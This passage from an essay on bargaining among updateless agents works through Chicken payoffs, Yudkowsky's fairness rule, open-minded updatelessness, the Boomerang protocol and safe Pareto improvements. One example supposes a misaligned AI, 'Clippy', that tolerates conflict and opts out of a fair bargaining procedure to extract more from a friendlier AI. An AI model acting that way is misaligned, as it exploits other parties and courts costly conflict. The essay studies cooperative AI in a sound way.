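He would, however, accept a bargain worth 10 to himself and 11 to the other player. The other player gets less than 12, so it has gained nothing by holding a different view of fairness. If the other player thinks 11 for Yudkowsky and 13 for itself would be fair, it can accept the bargain for the same reason, since Yudkowsky gets less than 11. Under this principle, a player accepts less than its fair share only if the other player also gets less than its own fair share.

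To apply it, each player lists bargains, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later bargain is worse for both players and more tilted against the player who wrote the list. For example, a player might start with 100 for each, then list 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two players should meet in between unless one has a very skewed idea of fairness, in which case they fall back on a Nash equilibrium. *Cooperative Oracles* later turned this idea into its sets of acceptable outcomes.

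A player in Chicken can create such intermediate bargains by randomizing, as in Yudkowsky's later example of dividing $10. Suppose the other player gets F from the fair outcome, W if the first player gives way and D if the first player refuses. Insisting then pays less than the fair outcome if the first player gives way with a probability below

(F − D)/(W − D).

In the running example of Chicken, with a fair coin as the standard, this limit is 2.5/4, or 62.5%, the same as in the commit-or-wait game. Rescaling Column's utilities doesn't change it.

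Column might also make a milder demand, such as a coin biased in its favour. The table assumes that they crash whenever Row refuses.

| How often Column demands to go Straight | Column's payoff if Row agrees | Row agrees at most | Row's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 2.8 | 89% | 1.96 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 77% | 1.35 |
| 100% | 4 | 62.5% | 0.625 |

In a published example of the rule, the player gives way much more often than in the running example. A crash gives each driver −100, and both get 0 if both Swerve. If only one Swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a fair coin to decide who goes Straight is worth 2 to each, so the limit on how often the player gives way is 102/105, or about 97%. The next table compares both examples with the harsher payoffs in Schwarz's textbook.

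| | Running example | Crash at −10 | Crash at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fair coin to each player | 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest safe probability of giving way | 62.5% | 91% | 97% |
| Conceder's payoff at that probability | 0.625 | −1.82 | −3.83 |
| Payoff from always giving way | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Payoff from never giving way | 0 | −10 | −100 |

When a crash is terrible for the player who insists, a 3% chance of one is enough to cancel the gain from insisting. Refusals are then rarer, but the player who refuses can still lose a lot. In the running example, the occasional crashes lower Row's payoff by 0.375 compared with always giving way, which is a quarter of the difference between Row's payoffs from the coin and from giving way. With a crash payoff of −100, they lower it by 2.83, nearly all of that difference. The rule still does far better than never giving way.

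Advocates of the rule would follow it against anyone who insists, even a stone with a threat written on it. Row gets less from such an opponent than it would by always Swerving, so whether the rule is better overall depends on how common these opponents are. Suppose a share n of opponents go Straight whatever Row does, and the rest learn Row's policy and respond to it. Always Swerving is worth 1, because every opponent then goes Straight. The rule is worth about 0.625n + 2.5(1 − n), which is more than 1 if n is below 80%. If a crash is worth −100, n has to be below about half. An updateless agent would have to get its estimate of n from its prior.

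Row also has to know Column's payoff from a crash. If that payoff might be either 0 or −10, the limits on how often Row can give way are 62.5% and 89% respectively, and Row must use the lower one to be sure of deterring Column. If Row gives way 89% of the time and the payoff is actually 0, Column averages 3.57 by insisting. Yudkowsky adds that Row must account for Column's other opportunities. A refusal doesn't deter a Column that can make the same demand of another Row without losing anything.

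### When both players think they are being fair

Yudkowsky assumes that each player can identify a fair outcome. If their standards differ, the rule limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and each believes they deserve $6. The first asks for $6. The second thinks $4 would be fair for the first, so they accept with a probability just under 2/3. The first then averages about $4 and the second about $2.67, compared with $5 each if they had agreed on an equal split. If each thinks they deserve $8, the averages fall to about $2 and $0.50.

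In the comments on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a version that wastes less. Each player states which outcome it considers fair, then receives what the *other* player considered fair for it. In the unequal Battle of the Sexes, a Row that favours the Nash solution and a Column that favours Kalai–Smorodinsky would get 2.8 and 1.17, up from the 2.57 and 0.93 they got when each followed its own formula. They could get these higher payoffs by matching on A 63% of the time, matching on B 27% and mismatching 10%.

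Under Armstrong's version, a player's stated standard affects only the other player's payoff, so a player loses nothing by stating a standard that leaves the other with very little. One commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whichever outcome is worst for the other player when several are equally good for themselves. Yudkowsky's version discourages them because each more selfish standard also slightly lowers the payoff of the player who holds it. Another commenter worked out that if both players set these penalties to suit themselves, the penalties shrink almost to nothing and the result approaches Armstrong's.

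Yudkowsky replied that the penalties must be large enough to outweigh what a player could gain from the few agents who accept unfair demands. In Chicken, suppose one Row in ten always gives way. The other Rows must then Swerve less than 58% of the time, rather than less than 62.5%, to keep Column's average payoff from insisting below 2.5. If more than five Rows in eight always give way, Column gains by insisting even if all the other Rows crash into it every time.

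The drivers can also concede only before they bind themselves to going Straight. If both have only announced that they will go Straight, and each then Swerves independently 62.5% of the time, they crash 14% of the time and receive an average payoff of 2.34. If both have already bound themselves, they crash.

A commenter on Soto's post about updatelessness therefore suggested building concessions into the programs that play the game. Alice and Bob each write a program for Chicken that can read the other's program. If Alice and Bob agree on which joint policy is best for the pair, such as a fair coin flip, the programs follow it. If they disagree, Alice's program caps Bob's average payoff at what he would have received under her preferred policy, minus a small penalty, and maximizes Alice's payoff within that cap. Bob's program does the reverse. With a penalty of 0.1, Alice's program would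 Swerve 60% of the time against a program that always goes Straight, and her average payoff would be 0.6.

The commenter reasoned that choosing a decision theory is a strategic move, and that under the fallback policy Bob does better by accepting Alice's joint policy than by insisting. Soto agreed that the choice is strategic but doubted the fallback policy for the same reason as Yudkowsky's rule, because its success depends on the players' priors.

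DiGiovanni makes a similar criticism of what he calls the "Fair Policy" of making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion. Its supporters assume that the other player will choose a policy in response to theirs, but they don't choose their own in response to the other player's, to avoid being exploited. The other player may reason the same way. In the running example, a Column that thinks Row will give way more than 62.5% of the time should insist, and Row's policy cannot deter Column if Column decided without considering it.

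DiGiovanni also objects that a player might refuse to take part in Yudkowsky's descending series of bargains. Suppose a misaligned AI, Clippy, doesn't mind conflict very much and is confident that a friendlier AI will back down without a fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, its opponent will know that the worst kind of conflict can't happen and may demand more. Clippy therefore opts out. The opponent could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part, but Clippy would have to verify what its opponent would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

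### Commitments that change with new possibilities

The players might instead leave some room to revise a commitment. Open-minded updatelessness, which Demski's work on learning drew on, applies to agents that have not thought of every relevant possibility. These agents cannot plan for the possibilities they missed, as they could for ones they merely considered unlikely.

In the standard example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that knows her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she goes Straight and the predictor Swerves, −1 if she Swerves and it goes Straight, and −10 if they crash. As far as Alice knows, every predictor does what is best for itself given her policy. She adopts the policy of always going Straight, expecting the predictor to Swerve. She then sees the predictor go Straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and go Straight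 whatever she does.

A closed-minded Alice would keep to her policy and crash. An updateful Alice would Swerve because she can see the predictor going Straight. An open-minded Alice asks what probability c she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, if she had thought of them, without counting the predictor's move as evidence. Always going Straight would have been worth −10c. Swerving whenever the predictor goes Straight would have been worth −1, since ordinary predictors would exploit this by going Straight too. She therefore Swerves if c is above 1/10.

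In the running example, always going Straight is worth 4(1 − c) and the more flexible policy is worth 1, so Alice should Swerve only if c is above 3/4. If she decides that she should have thought both kinds of predictor equally likely, she keeps going Straight in the running example but Swerves in the version with the harsher crash.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that going Straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and Swerve, it will go Straight too. Alice then gets −1, although the predictor would have Swerved if she had been closed-minded. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would make her exploitable, but in this game that means always going Straight, which is a mistake according to her revised prior. The proposal's developers show that an agent cannot in general be both unexploitable and optimal by its revised prior, and they prefer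 optimality.

One critic objected that any means of revoking a commitment gives up the advantage of having made it. The critic added that, for this purpose, a "crazy" opponent is no different from an ordinary one who managed to commit first. The proposal's developers replied that Alice doesn't give up expected value in the sense that matters to her, because she does what she would have committed to from the start if she had known about every kind of predictor she knows about now.

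Kokotajlo was not fully satisfied, pointing out that agents could still compete to influence one another, now by doing strange things that bring new possibilities to each other's attention. The proposal's developers answered that others can benefit only by making Alice aware of things she would have wanted to know about anyway. This seems to justify Alice's choice, and it limits the tactic somewhat, because if Alice had already considered crazy predictors, she would have no reason to revise her prior on meeting one. But even a fully aware agent may face an opponent that has bound itself in advance, so agents still have an incentive to commit first.

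Open-mindedness therefore corrects oversights but does not solve the selection problem for agents that have overlooked nothing. DiGiovanni points out that the proposal also requires an agent to convince others that it is updateless, which could be difficult if most agents normally respond to what they learn.

### Commitments with a delay

The Boomerang protocol gives drivers a chance to take back their commitments before these become binding. The name comes from the usual example of throwing a steering wheel out of the window. Here the wheel comes back after a fixed time, and the driver can catch it or let it go. The protocol needs a system that everyone trusts to record when each commitment was made, such as a blockchain or an international body. It has three basic rules:

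1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, which is the same for everyone.
2. Before the delay ends, the player submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. A player may make this decision depend on another player's decision only if the other player's delay ends first.

Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice commits to going Straight one second into the game. Bob does the same a second later, before noticing Alice's commitment. Without the protocol they would crash, but the protocol lets Bob submit the decision "withdraw my commitment if Alice keeps hers". Alice keeps hers, so Bob Swerves. Alice couldn't have submitted the same decision, because her delay ends before Bob's.

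Without the seal, Bob might announce that he will go Straight regardless, hoping to frighten Alice into withdrawing. If she can't know what he has decided, the conditional decision is at least as good for him as going Straight regardless, whatever she does.

An optional fourth rule lets the earlier player's decision depend on the later player's. In the example, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20 if only Alice goes Straight. Bob could offer to stop, publicly admit that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, provided that she stops too. She would get 11 and he would get −1. Alice can safely agree, since her withdrawal takes effect only if Bob does what he offered.

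The protocol selects an equilibrium by rewarding whoever commits first. If each player is equally likely to be first, each gets 2.5 on average in the running example, the same as with a fair coin. If Alice is always faster, she gets 4 every time. The protocol's designer accepts one race at the beginning and aims to prevent any others. Bob could still exploit a loophole by telling everyone his decision and paying a trusted third party to submit it under seal. Players could also bind themselves outside the system, or go Straight recklessly now to gain a reputation for it.

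These gaps are serious for two updateless agents. An updateless agent needs no outside system to bind itself, because it follows its policy anyway. Sealing a decision also achieves little if the other agent can predict it. If Alice can work out that Bob's policy is never to withdraw, he can influence her without revealing anything, and they are playing ordinary Chicken again.

A simpler revocable commitment has the same problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that could each demand 60% of a resource, with an exception if they find that the other has made an incompatible demand. Each may reason that an opponent who sees this exception will demand more to trigger it. Both then have a reason to leave the exception out, and if they do, their demands conflict.

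### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however equilibrium selection turns out. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They don't have to agree on who deserves the territory, only that they would both prefer not to fight. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea in 2022 for players who have representatives play for them and cannot put probabilities on what the representatives will do.

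*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends it to players who do have such probabilities. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. The paper defines a safe Pareto improvement as a rule that turns each pair of programs into a new pair. The new pair must always give both players at least as much as the original, and for at least one original pair it must give at least one player more.

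In a Battle of the Sexes with a third option, two people want to meet and can choose among three times. They get 3 and 1 if they both choose the first time, 1 and 3 if they both choose the second, 1 each if they both choose the third, and nothing if they choose different times. Each player might submit a program that always chooses their own favourite time, because they expect the other's program to give way to it. If both do this, they each get 0, even though the programs can read each other.

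The remedy is a program that can renegotiate:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both played their original strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they play the improvement.
4. Otherwise they play their original strategies.

If both programs propose replacing any mismatch with the third meeting time, the players get 1 each instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will be willing to use some renegotiating program if they are certain that others won't punish them for it. Not punishing means that when renegotiation fails, the other program treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would have treated the original one.

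This seems to create a second selection problem, since the players must now propose the same improvement. Row might propose replacing every mismatch with Row's favourite outcome, while Column might propose replacing it with Column's. To get around this, each program can announce a set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule that both players share picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for both.

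### How much the players can guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this is enough to guarantee each player the lowest payoff they could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. They call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In both example games, each player would be guaranteed a payoff of at least 1.

| Game | Each player's payoff from a conflict | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0 | 1 |
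| Chicken with a crash at −10 | −10 | −1 |
| Chicken with a crash at −100 | −100 | −1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0 | 1 |

In Chicken, a player's guaranteed payoff is what they get by Swerving while the other goes Straight, so a conflict leaves neither player worse off than if they had given way completely.

To see why players would accept this, suppose that both programs in the running Chicken example would go Straight and crash. Row can offer to replace the crash with any outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row between 1 and 4. The offer is safe for Row because Column could have got 1 by Swerving, so it doesn't reward Column for insisting on Straight. Column can likewise offer any outcome that gives Row exactly 1. The only outcome that both players offer gives each of them 1.

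The players could reach this point with a lottery in which both Swerve one-third of the time and crash two-thirds of the time, or they might find a less violent way to lose the same amount. If Row offered Column more than 1, Column would have less reason to accept an agreement that favours Row. That is why they don't Swerve every time and get 3 each, though this seems perverse. As in Yudkowsky's 2013 principle, the players can safely offer each other an improvement only if it doesn't reward insisting.

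A program also has to check the other player's set before adding this fallback to its own. If the two sets already overlap at an outcome worth 3 to Row and Row adds the fallback anyway, the selection rule might choose the fallback and leave Row with only 1. Row should therefore add the fallback only against programs with which it would otherwise do worse than the fallback.

The players don't need accurate beliefs about each other, or a common prior. This helps updateless agents, since earlier proposals often failed because the agents' priors differed. But each player must be certain that the other won't respond to the fallback by withdrawing better offers, so the proof doesn't cover an updateless agent whose prior gives even a small probability to opponents who punish renegotiation. The players must also be able to read each other's code exactly, and must prefer to renegotiate when it makes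 no difference to their expected payoff. Finally, they need the same selection rule, although DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no conflict of interest over which one to use, as with the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

The proof can't guarantee more than the Pareto meet minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that in games where the players' interests partly conflict, the players may hold beliefs under which they never improve on it, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly. Their losses are limited, but they still have to decide who gets the payoff of 4.

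### Keeping the fallback from raising demands

An improvement is safe only relative to what the players would otherwise have done. If they know that a fallback is coming, they may make higher demands, just as people with insurance may take more risks. In the running Chicken example, suppose the players replace every crash with a payoff of 1 each. If they still play the original mixed equilibrium strategies, each player's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25. But going Straight now gives a player 4 if the other Swerves and 1 if the other goes Straight, while Swerving gives 3 and 1. Going Straight is never worse than Swerving and sometimes better, so both players may as well go Straight every time. They then get 1 each, less than the average of 2 they would have got in the mixed equilibrium without the fallback.

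DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. Under "participation independence", a player demands the same amount whether or not the other player takes part in the improvement. Under "foreknowledge independence", a player demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other would not take part. Two players who always go Straight because they expect the fallback can satisfy the first condition, since neither changes its demand based on what the other actually does. They fail the second if they would have been more cautious without the fallback.

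It is still unclear which condition players should insist on. In the setting of the 2025 proof, where both players choose their programs at the same time, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make the improvement attractive to each player. DiGiovanni is less sure of the precise argument for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. I think the Chicken example is a good argument for it, because without it both players can lose from an arrangement meant to protect them.

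The same research agenda lists other gaps in the theory. The proof assumes that players commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni's unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, but the details still need checking. Players may also judge each other by crude signs, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those who do. The published algorithm also offers its fallback to any opponent willing to renegotiate in the same general way, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's behaviour would probably fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed it formally.

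Another kind of safe Pareto improvement may avoid the need to verify what a player would have demanded in other circumstances. An agent could give its successor a "surrogate goal", a new concern that the original agent doesn't share. If the successor is as willing to make concessions to protect this new concern as to protect the original one, and the new concern is slightly easier to threaten, opponents will threaten it instead. Carrying out such a threat then doesn't harm anything the original agent cared about. Opponents would only have to check that the successor really has the new goal. The order of decisions probably matters, since an agent that sets its demands before adopting the surrogate goal already knows that it has little to lose from threats.

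DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but worries that the systems or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out by making hasty commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April 2026, after a February workshop on how AI companies could make such improvements more likely, according to its *Summer Update 2026*.

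### Comparing games without predicting the equilibrium

Someone who can choose which game the players face may be able to help them without knowing how they select an equilibrium. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They make assumptions about how the outcomes of different games are related instead of predicting the outcome of any one game.

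Oesterheld and Conitzer's opening example uses three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra action that is always worse than another, and the second is the same game without it. The third has the same structure as the second, but doubles every payoff and adds 4. They assume that players ignore an action that is always worse, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. So if the players would crash in the first game, they would also crash in the third, and if one would Swerve in the first, the same one would Swerve in the third. Each possible outcome is better for both players in the third game, so the third game is a safe Pareto improvement on the first.

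In the running Chicken example, the same change turns payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 10 and 12. Someone who cares about both players should choose the new game for them, whether they would play the mixed equilibrium, reach a pure one or always crash.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding such improvements is co-NP-complete in general, so there is probably no method that solves every case quickly when there are many games and assumptions. But for a class of assumptions that includes the two above, we can efficiently find every improvement the assumptions imply by repeatedly combining known relations between games.

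The method assumes that players treat games with the same structure alike. This may fail if they rely on labels, since changing the labels along with the payoffs could lead them to a different equilibrium. The method also requires someone who can change the game. Two updateless agents already in a game of Chicken would have to agree on the change themselves, and they would still need another way to decide which of them should Swerve.
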